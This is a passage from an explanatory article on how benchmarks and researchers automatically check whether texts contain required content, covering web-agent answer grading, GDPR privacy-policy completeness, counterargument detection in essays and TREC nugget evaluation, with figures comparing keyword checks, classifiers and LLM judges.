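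Paraphrase becomes a problem again when the required answer is a statement, because a correct reply can word it differently. For example, one TimeWarp goal has the reference answer "No clothing brands are mentioned in the Polyester article." The designer can add alternative wordings, but this has the same trade-off as any longer keyword list.

### Asking five judges

Andreux and colleagues at the company H replaced WebArena's string checks with a majority vote by five copies of GPT-4.1 on the agent's answer. In principle this addresses both kinds of error, because a model can accept "The customer is Samantha Jones" and can reject a reply that names three customers when the question asks for one.

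It is hard to tell how well the panel worked, because Andreux and colleagues give no score under the original string checks. Without one, a reader cannot tell how many verdicts the panel changed or in which direction. Andreux and colleagues were scoring their own agent, Surfer 2, and reported a record 69.6% on WebArena after also correcting 71 tasks by hand. With the panel but without those corrections, the score was 67.4%, a difference of about 18 tasks. The panel may well have lowered the score, since it is stricter than a substring search. But a company that changes the marking scheme for its own product and then announces a record should also publish the result under the old scheme.

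Voting removes only some of a judge's errors. Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of LLM-based evaluation at 5 to 10%. If each of five judges erred 10% of the time, and independently, at least three would err together in only 0.9% of cases:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

Five copies of one model do not make independent errors. Voting helps when the judge's verdict on a borderline reply varies between runs. But if GPT-4.1 consistently misreads a certain kind of answer, all five copies will tend to misread it, and the error rate on such answers won't fall. Voting also can't fix a wrong reference, which is why the 71 corrections were necessary.

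### Fixing the form of the reply

A third group of designers did the opposite and removed the LLM judge. They audited all 812 of the benchmark's tasks to produce a revised version, *WebArena Verified* (2025). The project's home page, ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, lists LLM judging and substring matching among the things they removed. The agent now has to return its answer in labelled fields, and a program compares each field according to its type. The designers report about 11% fewer false fails on the one agent they tested. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, uses WebArena Verified's evaluator to score 789 of the tasks.

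ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* release notes describe a task that originally asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. Agents interpreted "full address" differently, which made their replies difficult to compare. The new version asks for a name, a state and a zip code, which a program can check easily, but it no longer tests whether the agent found the street. The old reply quoted in the notes also had a more basic error that no format would fix. It said there was one such airport, but the sample answer in the new format lists two.

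Miyai and colleagues use a lighter version of the same idea. When they want an exact match, they tell the agent in the task to provide only the answer. Both solutions require the tester to dictate the form of the reply, so they are reasonable for a database query but useless for an essay.

A string check is the right tool when the answer is distinctive enough not to turn up by accident and has one accepted form, or a few that the designer can list. For example, TimeWarp's shop issues a code such as "59EC38CAE8" after each purchase, and no one can paraphrase such a code. When Ishmam and Marino gave GPT-5.1, acting as the judge, three correct codes in a different order from the reference, it rejected them, although the task had not asked for any order. A program that looks for each code would accept them. Email addresses and most full names are nearly as safe to check this way. A small number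 is safe in a field of its own, but in prose the checker also has to determine what the number refers to.

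## Information that the law requires in a privacy policy

Most of the required answers in web-agent tests are strings that a designer can write down in advance. A privacy policy, which explains what a company does with people's personal data, has to cover a fixed list of topics, but each company covers them in its own words.

The European Union's list is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 13 lists what an organisation must tell people when it collects data from them, and Article 14 covers data that it gets from somewhere else. Neither article prescribes any wording. Under Article 13, for example, an organisation must give "the period for which the personal data will be stored" or, if it can't, the criteria that determine the period. Article 14 requires it to say "from which source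 the personal data originate".

Some items are required only under certain conditions. A company must mention "the existence of the right to withdraw consent at any time" only if consent is its legal basis for using the data, so a company that relies on a contract instead can leave this out. Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025), in *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies using Large Language Models*, divide the two articles into 21 requirements and note that breaches can cost a company up to 4% of its annual turnover.

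Because the law names the items, one might expect paraphrase to be the main problem for a keyword check. Suppose a check for the storage period looks for "retention", "retain" or "storage". It would reject a policy that said "We delete your account details three years after you close your account", although that sentence gives the exact period. It would accept a policy with the heading "Data retention" and nothing under it. (Both policies are invented.)

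### Turning the law into rules

*AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies*, by Amaral, Abualhaija and colleagues (2021), has the most detailed comparison between keywords and a better method. They worked with lawyers from the firm Linklaters to divide the required information into 56 types on three levels. For instance, the type for people's rights has a subtype for the right to complain, which has a subtype for complaints to a supervisory authority.

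They then wrote 23 criteria as if-then rules. Five have no condition, so every policy must state the company's identity, its contact details, the purposes of the processing, the storage period and a set of four basic rights.

For some of the other criteria, the program can determine from the policy itself whether the condition is met. If a policy names consent as a legal basis, the program checks whether it mentions the right to withdraw consent and the rights to erasure, objection and data portability (getting one's data in a form that another service can use).

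Other conditions depend on facts that the policy may not mention. A company based outside Europe has to name a representative in Europe, and a company that sends data abroad has to say so. A policy that does not mention transfers is complete only if the company makes none, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether it does. Amaral and colleagues therefore have someone who knows the company fill in a six-question questionnaire before the check.

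Sixteen of the criteria produce a "violation" if the information is missing. The other seven produce a "warning" if a policy covers an item only in part, for example by mentioning transfers abroad but not the legal safeguards for them. A lawyer then decides whether the omission breaks the law. Amaral and colleagues call a policy that passes "complete" rather than "compliant" because their program detects only whether the information is present.

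### How the program classifies sentences

Their program, CompAI, learns each type of information from sentences that people have labelled. It doesn't use written hypotheses, as an NLI classifier would, or a prompted judge. The team collected 234 policies from the investment fund industry, with 19,847 sentences, and four outside annotators labelled most of them. The team set aside 48 policies for the test.

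CompAI first replaces names, places and contact details with general labels, so "info@hikari.jp" becomes "email". It then represents each word as a list of 100 numbers, chosen so that words which appear in similar contexts have similar numbers, and averages these lists over the sentence. Averaging discards word order, so "We share data with banks but not insurers" and "We share data with insurers but not banks" would get the same average. This matters little if the program only has to detect that a sentence is about sharing data.

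Three methods then propose labels:

- A trained classifier for each type on the top two levels decides whether the sentence belongs to it.
- A similarity test compares the sentence with the average of the training sentences for that type, and accepts it if the cosine similarity is at least 0.9.
- A keyword search looks for terms that the team collected while labelling.

CompAI identifies a top-level type if either the classifier or the similarity test detects it. The same rule applies to a subtype if CompAI has already found the type above it; otherwise, two of the three methods must agree. The lowest-level types had too few training examples, so CompAI relies on keywords to identify them, and only after it has found the subtype above.

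A sentence saying "We may transfer your personal data" to other countries resembles a statement of the right to data portability because the two share many words. As a last step, CompAI therefore drops the portability label if none of the eight sentences before or after is about people's rights.

### Where keyword search went wrong

For comparison, Amaral and colleagues ran the keyword lists alone, counting an item as present if any of its keywords occurred anywhere in the policy. Both programs looked for omissions, so a missed omission is a false pass and a false alarm is a false fail. Precision here is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of real omissions that the program found.

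| Method | Omissions found | Omissions missed (false passes) | False alarms (false fails) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompAI | 300 | 34 | 23 | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| Keyword search | 174 | 159 | 82 | 68.0% | 52.3% |

Amaral and colleagues put the gain at 24.5 percentage points in precision and 38 in recall. They call all 334 omissions violations in their abstract, but 49 are warnings. The counts for the keyword search add up to 333 omissions.

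Paraphrase explains surprisingly little of the gap. On storage periods, the keyword search found seven of the ten omissions with no false alarms, while CompAI found eight with two false alarms. People compiled the keyword list from real policies, and it evidently includes terms other than "retention".

The larger problem was that the search matched words about something else. Three criteria, on contact details for the company, its European representative and its data protection officer (the person who oversees its handling of data), accounted for 80 of the 159 missed omissions. A keyword search can find an email address but can't identify whose it is. Another 22 missed omissions involved the requirement to explain what happens if someone refuses to provide data. The search marked all 48 policies as containing this explanation, but only 26 did.

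Conditional items also add a source of error that unconditional items don't have, because the search can misjudge whether the condition applies. The keyword search classified all 48 policies as relying on consent, when only 39 did. It therefore required the other nine to mention the right to withdraw consent and the three other rights. This rule produced 19 false alarms with the keyword search and one with CompAI. At least 18 of the 19 must have come from those nine policies, since the search missed at most one of the rights that were present. Adding a keyword to the list for the condition can therefore turn a pass into a fail.

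Amaral and colleagues weakened the test by assuming that every criterion depending on the questionnaire applied to every policy. The eight criteria that depend directly on the questionnaire's answers account for 168 of the 334 omissions. Ninety of these omissions concern the European representative, whom only three of the 48 policies named, but a fund based in Luxembourg doesn't need one. So the finding that all 48 policies were incomplete is weak evidence that the funds had broken the law.

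The assumption also somewhat inflates CompAI's results, because an omission is easy to detect when almost every policy has it. Without the two criteria about representatives, CompAI found 210 of 244 omissions (86%) with 22 false alarms. Keyword search found 130 of 243 (53%) with 81 false alarms, so CompAI's advantage is still large. It is less clear whether that advantage carries over to other industries, since the training and test policies all came from investment funds.

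### Checks with language models

A language model can do the same job without thousands of labelled sentences. In *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li (2025) used open-source models to look for 34 clauses drawn from the GDPR and nine US state laws. They report an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.94, with no task below 0.84. Earlier methods mostly scored below 0.8.

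Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2026), in *Overcoming Language Barriers*, studied how a 2023 change in Swiss law affected privacy policies, which required checking policies in several languages. They gave GPT-5 a whole policy and the codebook their human annotators had used, and it answered all the codebook's questions in one pass. On 120 policies in German, French, Italian and English, F1 was above 0.90 for most combinations of language and item. A keyword list would have needed a separate version for each language.

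These scores are impressive, but both teams chose items that suit a yes-or-no question. Nenadic and colleagues left out the storage period because it isn't binary, and dropped a question about data protection officers because the terminology was inconsistent. Xie and colleagues left out the company's "legitimate interests", which they consider the most ambiguous clause in the GDPR. They also did not check whether each policy was legally complete, because they would have had to work out which laws applied to each site. Amaral and colleagues used the questionnaire to handle that problem, which a better model does not remove.

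Cory and colleagues kept all 21 requirements but set a harder task, in which eight models had to label the exact words that met each requirement in 200 privacy policies for Android apps. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.73 for recognising which requirements a passage addressed and 0.59 for marking the right words. The score for marking words was 0.86 for the company's contact details, but no model exceeded 0.39 for storage periods. A model can recognise the right sentence and still mark too much or too little of it, so these low scores don't mean that the models would miss most storage periods when checking a whole policy.

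But some of the mistakes were about meaning. The models often confused the company's contact details with those of its data protection officer, as the keyword search had, because it isn't always clear in a policy whose details are given. A second pass, in which each model reviewed its own labels, generally found more of the required information but also added wrong labels. Llama 3.3's precision in recognising requirements fell from 0.53 to 0.40. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In the published version of the study, Cory, Rieder and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy improved significantly when they split the task into steps and added retrieval and a separate step for classifying passages.

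*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on conditional items. It compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with two older programs on the policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok and WhatsApp. Each model received either a short prompt describing only the task or a detailed one with definitions and the relevant legal requirements.

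One of the programs, AutoCompliance, checks whether a policy contains the items in Article 13. It scored an F1 of 48%, while the models scored between 85% and 94%. GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the short prompt than with the detailed one. The other program, PolicyChecker, also covers Article 14 and separates items that are always mandatory from those that depend on a condition. It scored 68.7%. GPT-5.2 scored lower with the short prompt, at 60.4%, but the detailed prompt raised it to 89.4%. The detailed prompt also raised Gemini from 79.1% to 89.9%.

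So even a strong model still needed the rules explained. The detailed prompt changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from explaining the conditions. Ten policies is also a small sample.

The scores also depend on what a study accepts as a disclosure. One of the ten policies mentions checking a user's identity "before granting you access to your personal information". Aryal and colleagues count this as telling users about their right of access, and count AutoCompliance as wrong for missing it. But Article 13 requires companies to disclose "the existence of the right", which the sentence only implies. Nenadic and colleagues accept only explicit mentions, so their annotators might well have marked the right as missing. Cory and colleagues interpret the law itself more strictly, saying that a company must also explain what people's rights mean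 and how to use them.

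## The instruction to include a counterargument

A lawyer can list what a privacy policy must state before reading it, but nobody can make such a list for "Include a counterargument", because the same point can oppose the author's position in one essay and support it in another. For example, the slow construction of nuclear plants is a counterargument only if the essay favors nuclear power.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared opinion pieces by people with essays by language models on the same questions. In 26 debates with two clear sides, it paired essays from opposite sides and measured the share of supporting points in one essay that had a close match in the other. The average was 6.5% for human writers and 12.7% for models. In a debate on child labour, one model's essay argued for applying Western standards worldwide and another argued against it, but both warned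 that bans can push children into more dangerous informal work. The first essay used this to argue that governments should also support poor families, and the second used it to argue against blanket bans.

A checker therefore has to identify the author's position before looking for an opposing one. It can do this from the text alone, whereas checking which viewpoints a text has omitted from its sources also requires the sources. But the position can still be hard to find. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) found that 48% of the main claims in a collection of web texts were implicit.

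### Named, developed or answered

Suppose an essay argues that a city should close its high street to cars. The sentence "Some shopkeepers disagree" names an opposing view without giving a reason for it. "Shopkeepers expect to lose trade, because a third of their customers arrive by car" develops the view. A writer who then says that sales rose during a trial closure has also answered it.

Researchers don't all use the same terms for these parts. *The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and understanding argumentative and discourse elements* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2022) defines a counterclaim as a claim that refutes another claim or gives an opposing reason to the position, and a rebuttal as a claim that refutes a counterclaim. Kim and colleagues add the concession, in which a writer grants that an opposing concern has force and does not go on to attack it. Habernal and Gurevych,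 however, call the opposing view itself the "rebuttal" and the reply to it the "refutation", so counts of rebuttals from these studies would measure different things.

The instruction "Include a counterargument" doesn't specify how much the writer has to do. Some essay-marking schemes avoid this ambiguity by scoring each part separately. *Design, implementation, and evaluation of an online supported peer feedback module*, a study of students' argumentative essays, scores the counterarguments, their justification and the response to them each from zero (not mentioned) to three (mentioned, elaborated and justified). Keyword matching can't make these distinctions, because a phrase such as "critics argue that" can appear with or without a reason or a reply.

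### Cue words in 402 student essays

Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays*, tested how well a program can check this requirement. They wanted software that would tell students when they had considered only their own side. They used 402 essays, averaging about 366 words and punctuation marks, in which annotators had marked every argument for or against the author's position. One opposing argument was enough for an essay to count as including the other side, and 251 essays (62.4%) had none.

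People could make this judgment fairly reliably. Three annotators each labelled the same 80 essays, with an observed agreement of 90% and a κ of 0.786. (κ corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect.) Judging whether a single claim supports or attacks the author's position was somewhat harder. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), which describes the annotation of the same collection, reports 88.5% agreement and a κ of 0.623 for that task.

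Stab and Gurevych then trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate two classes. They tried six sets of features:

- the single words in the essay
- pairs of grammatically related words
- the grammatical rules that a parser used to analyse its sentences
- 47 adversative phrases, which signal a contrast as "although" does
- the sentiment of its sentences
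- the relations between its clauses, such as contrast

The program recorded which of five categories of adversative phrase, such as concession or dismissal, appeared in the essay, and whether they appeared in the body or in the introduction or conclusion.

For comparison, they used a keyword check that passes any essay containing "Admittedly" or "argue that". They found these two phrases by ranking word sequences on how informative each was about the presence of an opposing argument. If they did the ranking on the same essays they used to score the check, its score is probably a little too high.

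| Method | Accuracy | Essays with an opposing argument that it passed (of 151) | Essays without one that it passed (of 251) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail every essay | 62.4% | 0 | 0 |
| "Admittedly" or "argue that" | 71.1% | about 57 | about 23 |
| Best classifier | 75.6% | about 87 | about 34 |
| Human annotators (80 essays) | 90.0% | – | – |

The approximate counts follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that Stab and Gurevych report. Both programs were right about 72% of the time when they passed an essay, but the classifier found more of the opposing arguments. It still missed more than 40% of them.

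Stab and Gurevych report that their classifier reaches 84% of human performance, which is its accuracy divided by the annotators'. This measure overstates the classifier's performance, because a program that fails every essay would reach 69%. The classifier closed only about half of the gap between that program and the annotators.

Stab and Gurevych report that adversative phrases and single words were the two best feature sets when tested individually, but they give no score for either. On their development data, removing the adversative phrases from the full set of features lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 73.6%, while removing sentiment or clause relations did not lower it. The best combination was single words, grammatical rules and adversative phrases. The adversative phrases are therefore informative, but the two-phrase check is the closest thing in the study to a keyword check with a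 published score.

The classifier wrongly failed 29 essays in all 100 test runs, and the opposing arguments in these essays had no verbal signal. It also wrongly passed 14 essays in every run, most of which used words such as "but" in some other sense.

Introductions are especially likely to cause false passes because students like to begin by describing the controversy. Wang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Automated Evaluation for Student Argumentative Writing*, reproduce an essay on cloning from the same collection that opens with "Some people argue for and others against". The writer continues with "However" and declares cloning an important technology. Up to that point, the essay contains two likely cue words and no reason against cloning. Wang and colleagues also report that features based on single words do worse when the test essays answer a question that was not in the training data, so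 a list of cue words may work less well on a new topic.

Stab and Gurevych also tried a more principled program, which finds each argument and then decides whether it supports or opposes the author's position. Its macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.648, against 0.710 for their own classifier on the same essays. The program has to get several steps right in a row, but unlike a verdict on the whole essay, it can show a student where the opposing argument is.

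### What rarity does to precision

The student essays included opposing views unusually often. Habernal and Gurevych had three annotators label 340 web texts about controversies in education, mostly comments and forum posts. They found that 85% of the texts did not address any opposing side. Only 8% presented a view opposing the author's claim, and 4% also answered it. Another 4% were neutral overall and argued for both sides.

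When opposing views are rare, even a fairly cautious cue-word check produces mostly false passes. If a share *p* of texts contain an opposing view, and the check passes a share *r* of those texts and a share *f* of the others, then the share of passes that are correct is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For the two-phrase check, *r* is about 0.38 and *f* about 0.09. If those rates stayed the same in other collections, the results per 1,000 texts would be as follows.

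| Share of texts with an opposing view | Correct passes | False passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.6% (student essays) | 143 | 56 | 72% |
| 15% (web texts that consider the other side at all) | 57 | 77 | 43% |
| 8% (web texts that oppose the author's own claim) | 30 | 83 | 27% |

The rates would not stay exactly the same. The comments average 164 words and punctuation marks, less than half the length of the student essays, which leaves less room for an accidental match. People who post comments also probably write "Admittedly" less often than students do. But the effect does appear in real data. *ArguLens* (2026), an open-source system for scoring essays, includes a classifier that labels single sentences. Of 12,000 test sentences from American school essays, only 343 were counterclaims. The classifier found 76% of them and, judging by its figures, mislabelled only about 2% of the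 other sentences, but half of the sentences it labelled as counterclaims were something else.

When a model is told to include a counterargument, most of its texts will presumably contain one. If 90% do, the precision of the two-phrase check rises to about 97%. But the check finds only 38% of opposing arguments, so it rejects 62% of the texts that followed the instruction, however common such texts are. For someone testing whether models follow instructions, these false fails are a more serious problem than false passes.

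### Asking an entailment classifier

An NLI classifier can replace word lists. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) showed how to use one to label texts "zero-shot", meaning without any labelled examples for the task. They turn each label into a hypothesis by inserting it into a sentence, so "sports" becomes "this text is about sports". The text to classify is the premise, and it receives the label if the classifier predicts that it entails the hypothesis. They also write a second hypothesis using the label's dictionary definition, and accept the label if the text entails either one.

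To check for a counterargument, the hypothesis would be "this text contains a counterargument" or, with the term defined, "this text contains an argument against its author's position". This takes a minute to set up, but the task is difficult for the classifier. Most training examples for entailment pair a short premise with a claim about what it describes. Here the hypothesis is about the premise's structure, so the classifier would have to identify the author's position and find a passage that opposes it.

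An evaluator could instead write the opposing view as the hypothesis, such as "Closing the street would hurt shops". But writers usually attribute opposing views to someone else, and "Shopkeepers say that closing the street would hurt shops" does not entail that it would, so a strict classifier would reject a good counterclaim. The evaluator can avoid this by writing "Some people say that closing the street would hurt shops", but an essay that opposes the closure and quotes the shopkeepers as support would also entail that hypothesis.

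Yin and colleagues tested their method on topics, emotions and situations such as a need for shelter, but not on roles in an argument. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, found reason to doubt the method even on those easier tasks. They tested the classifiers that Yin and colleagues had released, adding three more datasets. When they randomly shuffled the words of each text, the accuracy of the classifier trained on MNLI, a large collection of entailment examples, rose by 1.6 percentage points on one set of topics and 2.7 on another, and fell by 6.4 on sentiment. They concluded that such classifiers may be relying on shallow word patterns.

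Ignoring word order matters less than it seems to when a classifier checks for a topic, because a person could also recognise a text about football from its shuffled words. It matters a lot for counterarguments. A classifier that ignores word order cannot distinguish "Cars are convenient, but they pollute" from "Cars pollute, but they are convenient", because both contain the same words, even though the first grants a point to drivers and the second grants one to their critics.

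The results were also unstable. Ma and colleagues trained the same model five times with different settings and random starting points. All five versions scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on entailment, but their accuracy on one set of topics ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%. An evaluator can therefore infer little from a good entailment score about how well a classifier will do on a new kind of hypothesis. On sentiment, the underlying language model did better without entailment training (79.7%) than the best of the released entailment classifiers (71.7%). Ma and colleagues also tried three methods of reducing the classifiers' reliance on word overlap. All three helped on a test designed to detect that reliance, but none meaningfully improved text classification.

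This research used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and later work is a little more hopeful. *LIME* (2022) accepts the criticism but finds that self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own labels on new texts, largely removes the problem. But the problem is not solved. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to search entailment data for superficial patterns, including the presence of particular words, that go with the right label without being a reason for it.

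### Labels from people and from language models

The largest collection of labelled counterclaims is the PERSUADE corpus, which Crossley and colleagues compiled from more than 25,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Two trained raters independently marked seven elements in each essay, including counterclaims and rebuttals, and a third resolved disagreements. More than 2,000 teams then competed to reproduce the labels automatically, and the winning model was just over 75% accurate across all the elements. A classifier can do much worse on the rare ones. In the ArguLens figures, precision was 78% for ordinary claims, 50% for counterclaims and 53% for rebuttals.

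Kim and colleagues instead used an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash. They gave it a whole essay and definitions of eight roles, including counterclaim, rebuttal and concession, and asked it to label every paragraph with one or more roles, or none. To check the labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 83 paragraphs and then agreed on a final version. The judge matched the final labels on 51.3% of paragraphs (κ = 0.44), which is poor, but the two researchers had matched each other on only 54.2% (κ = 0.49). A match required exactly the same set of labels, so a judge that found a counterclaim but missed a concession in the same paragraph would have received no credit for that paragraph. Kim and colleagues do not report how well the judge did on counterclaims alone.

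In *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues (2025) had graduate students rate six skills in 500 PERSUADE essays. One was how well the writer used counterarguments, rated on a five-level scale. The researchers found that no one could evaluate the counterarguments unless the writer had a clear conclusion. They also lowered the threshold for agreement between raters from the typical 0.8 to 0.6. Across the six skills, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model they trained on the human ratings, did better than GPT-5, which was given only a prompt. The models did worst on skills where neighbouring levels differed subtly or some levels were rare.

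In the comments and forum posts, Habernal and Gurevych's annotators agreed moderately well on which words gave reasons for the author's claim (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on which words stated an opposing view, and hardly at all on which words replied to one. When one annotator marked a word as part of a reply, another gave it the same label only 13% of the time. Replies are hard to label partly because they also support the author's claim, so they look like any other reason.

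At the other extreme, *The Influence of Reading Texts on L2 Reading-to-Write Argumentative Writing* reports almost perfect agreement between two researchers on counterarguments and rebuttals, but the result comes from only ten student papers. Judging the quality of an argument's parts is harder than finding them. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) leaves out the PERSUADE ratings of each element's effectiveness because the raters agreed so little.

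| What people had to decide | Source | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of ten papers are counterarguments or rebuttals | *The Influence of Reading Texts* | 0.96–0.97 |
| Whether an essay contains an opposing argument | Stab and Gurevych | 0.79 |
| All the roles of a paragraph | Kim and colleagues | 0.49 |
| Which words state an opposing view (comments and forum posts) | Habernal and Gurevych | 0.37 |
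| How effective an element is | *Automated Essay Scoring* | 0.32 |
| Which words answer an opposing view (comments and forum posts) | Habernal and Gurevych | 0.08 |

These studies used different texts and somewhat different statistics, so small differences between their figures are not meaningful. The large differences suggest that an evaluator should ask one yes-or-no question about the whole text when that is enough. An LLM judge may also do better on such a question than on Kim and colleagues' nine-way labelling, although none of these studies tested that directly.

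### One paragraph and five checks

The following paragraph is an invented example from an essay that has already argued for closing the high street to cars. The verdicts on it come from reading it, not from running any model.

"Shopkeepers expect to lose trade because of the closure. A third of their customers arrive by car, and a sofa is too big to take home on the bus. During last summer's trial closure, takings rose, and the furniture shop now delivers for free."

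The first sentence states a counterclaim, the second develops it, and the third answers it, so the paragraph meets even a strict version of the requirement.

| Check | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Admittedly" or "argue that" | Fail (false fail) | Neither phrase occurs |
| A longer list with "but", "however", "although" and "critics" | Fail (false fail) | None of the words occurs |
| Entailment of "this text contains a counterargument", from the paragraph alone | Fail (false fail) | The essay's position is not in the paragraph, so the right label is neutral |
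| Entailment of "shopkeepers expect the closure to cost them trade" | Pass (correct) | The first sentence states it, but the evaluator had to guess which objection the writer would choose |
| LLM judge with the whole essay | Should pass | It has to connect the paragraph with a position stated elsewhere |

The word lists can just as easily accept a text that has no counterargument. Suppose the writer had written only, "Some people argue that the closure should begin in June, but September would suit the schools better." Both lists would pass it, although the disagreement is only about when the closure should begin.

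Now suppose the original paragraph appears, unchanged, in an essay against the closure. The shopkeepers' fears now support the author's position, and the rise in takings becomes the counterclaim, which the author leaves unanswered. The first four checks give the same results because each is applied only to the paragraph. A judge that reads the whole essay should still pass it if the criterion requires only a counterargument, but should fail it if the criterion also requires a reply.

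## Required facts in answers to open questions: the TREC evaluations

Required facts are easier to list in advance than counterarguments. Someone who has read about the Cassini space probe can list the facts that a good answer to "What is the Cassini space probe?" should contain, then check an answer for each one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began evaluating answers this way in 2003, at its annual Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Research groups run their systems on the same questions, and NIST's assessors judge the answers. Researchers can then test automatic checkers against the assessors' verdicts on individual facts.

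### How assessors use nuggets

In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes the pilot study for the method. An assessor read all the systems' responses to a question, listed the relevant facts, or nuggets, and marked as vital those that a good definition had to include. The assessor then checked each response for every nugget. The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets, three of them vital: his being an actor, his accident, and his treatment. One system's response contained two of the vital nuggets and one of the others. Its recall was 2/3, because recall counts only vital nuggets.

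Recall alone would give full marks to a system that returned every document it had. Assessors could not reliably count all the facts in a response, so Voorhees used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each nugget found, vital or not, earns an allowance of 100 characters. Precision *P* is 1 for a response within its allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the length. The score combines *P* with the recall of vital nuggets, *R*:

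*F* = (β² + 1)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*).

TREC set β to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in the next two years, which made recall count far more than precision. If the Reeve response had been twice as long as its allowance, its score with β = 5 would have fallen only from 0.675 to 0.658.

Two assessors independently judged the answers to each of the 25 pilot questions. The second gave average scores that were 0.035 to 0.109 higher for all eight runs (a run is one system's answers to all the questions). But the two sets of scores ranked the runs in the same order, except for two that were almost tied. Even human readers therefore agreed much better on which systems were best than on how much the answers covered.

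### Counting shared words

Reading every answer was slow, and researchers had to wait for the yearly evaluation to learn whether a change to their system had helped. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, tried to replace the reading with a program called POURPRE. It keeps the assessors' nuggets but scores each one by the share of its words that occur in the answer. The matching words must all come from the same passage, which reduces accidental matches. These fractions replace the assessor's yes-or-no verdicts in the formula.

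Three examples from the longer journal version, Lin and Demner-Fushman's *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), show how little such a fraction can reveal. The word counts below treat "Dole's" as "Dole".

| Nugget | Response | Words shared | Same fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Dole's Press Secretary | Ari Fleischer, spokesman for … Elizabeth Dole | 2 of 4 | Yes |
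| Harlem civil rights leader | New York civil rights activist | 2 of 4 | Nearly |
| tropical capsaicin relieves pain of shingles | Epilepsy drug relieves pain from … shingles | 3 of 6 | No, a different drug |

All three would get half credit.

POURPRE nevertheless ranked systems much as the assessors did. Researchers usually measure this agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. They usually consider a value above 0.8 good and aim for 0.9.

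| TREC year | Runs | τ with official ranking | Pairs of runs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 54 | 0.88 | 81 of 1,431 (5.7%) |
| 2004 | 63 | 0.83 | 157 of 1,953 (8.0%) |
| 2005 | 72 | 0.71 | 357 of 2,556 (14.0%) |

In 2003, the official scores of every swapped pair of runs were within 0.061 of each other. Voorhees had estimated that scores must differ by about 0.1 before anyone can be confident that one run is better, so none of the swaps reversed a reliable difference.

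But the run that assessors scored highest in 2005 did poorly under POURPRE. A trained librarian had written it, summarising the facts instead of copying sentences. Most other runs were extracts from the news articles that the nuggets came from, so they shared words with the nuggets. Current language models write more like the librarian, so POURPRE's good results from 2003 are a poor guide to how well it would score their answers.

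The librarian's run explains little of the overall drop in 2005, since τ without it was still only 0.73. Lin and Demner-Fushman attribute the drop mainly to questions with very few vital nuggets. For the F16 fighter, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974, so an answer without that fact scored zero whatever else it covered. Treating every nugget as vital raised τ for 2005 to 0.81.

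The vital labels were also somewhat arbitrary. For the company Bausch & Lomb, an assessor had marked the number of employees and the annual revenue as vital but not the location of the headquarters. Lin and Demner-Fushman reassigned the vital labels at random, left the human verdicts unchanged, and got rankings with a τ of 0.78 to 0.84 against the official ones. POURPRE matched the official ranking about as closely, so they doubted that refining it would do much more than fit the "whims" of one assessor. In 2006, TREC began to combine several assessors' opinions on which nuggets matter, and Dang and Lin (2007) found that this made the evaluation more stable.

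### Why a good ranking can hide wrong verdicts

Suppose a checker finds a share *h* of the facts that answers contain, and wrongly credits a share *f* of the facts that they lack. If a system's answers contain a share *s* of the required facts, its expected score is

*hs* + *f*(1 − *s*) = *f* + (*h* − *f*)*s*.

This rises with *s* whenever *h* is larger than *f*, so over enough questions even a bad checker puts the systems in the right order. Suppose *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3. A system that covers half the facts scores 0.45 and one that covers 40% scores 0.42. The checker ranks them correctly even though it is wrong about 35% of the facts for the first system. The argument also assumes that *h* and *f* are the same for every system. This was not true of POURPRE, which was less likely to find the facts in the librarian's answers.

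A correct ranking may be enough for choosing between two systems, but not for deciding whether one particular text meets a requirement, because a single text provides only one result and averaging requires several.

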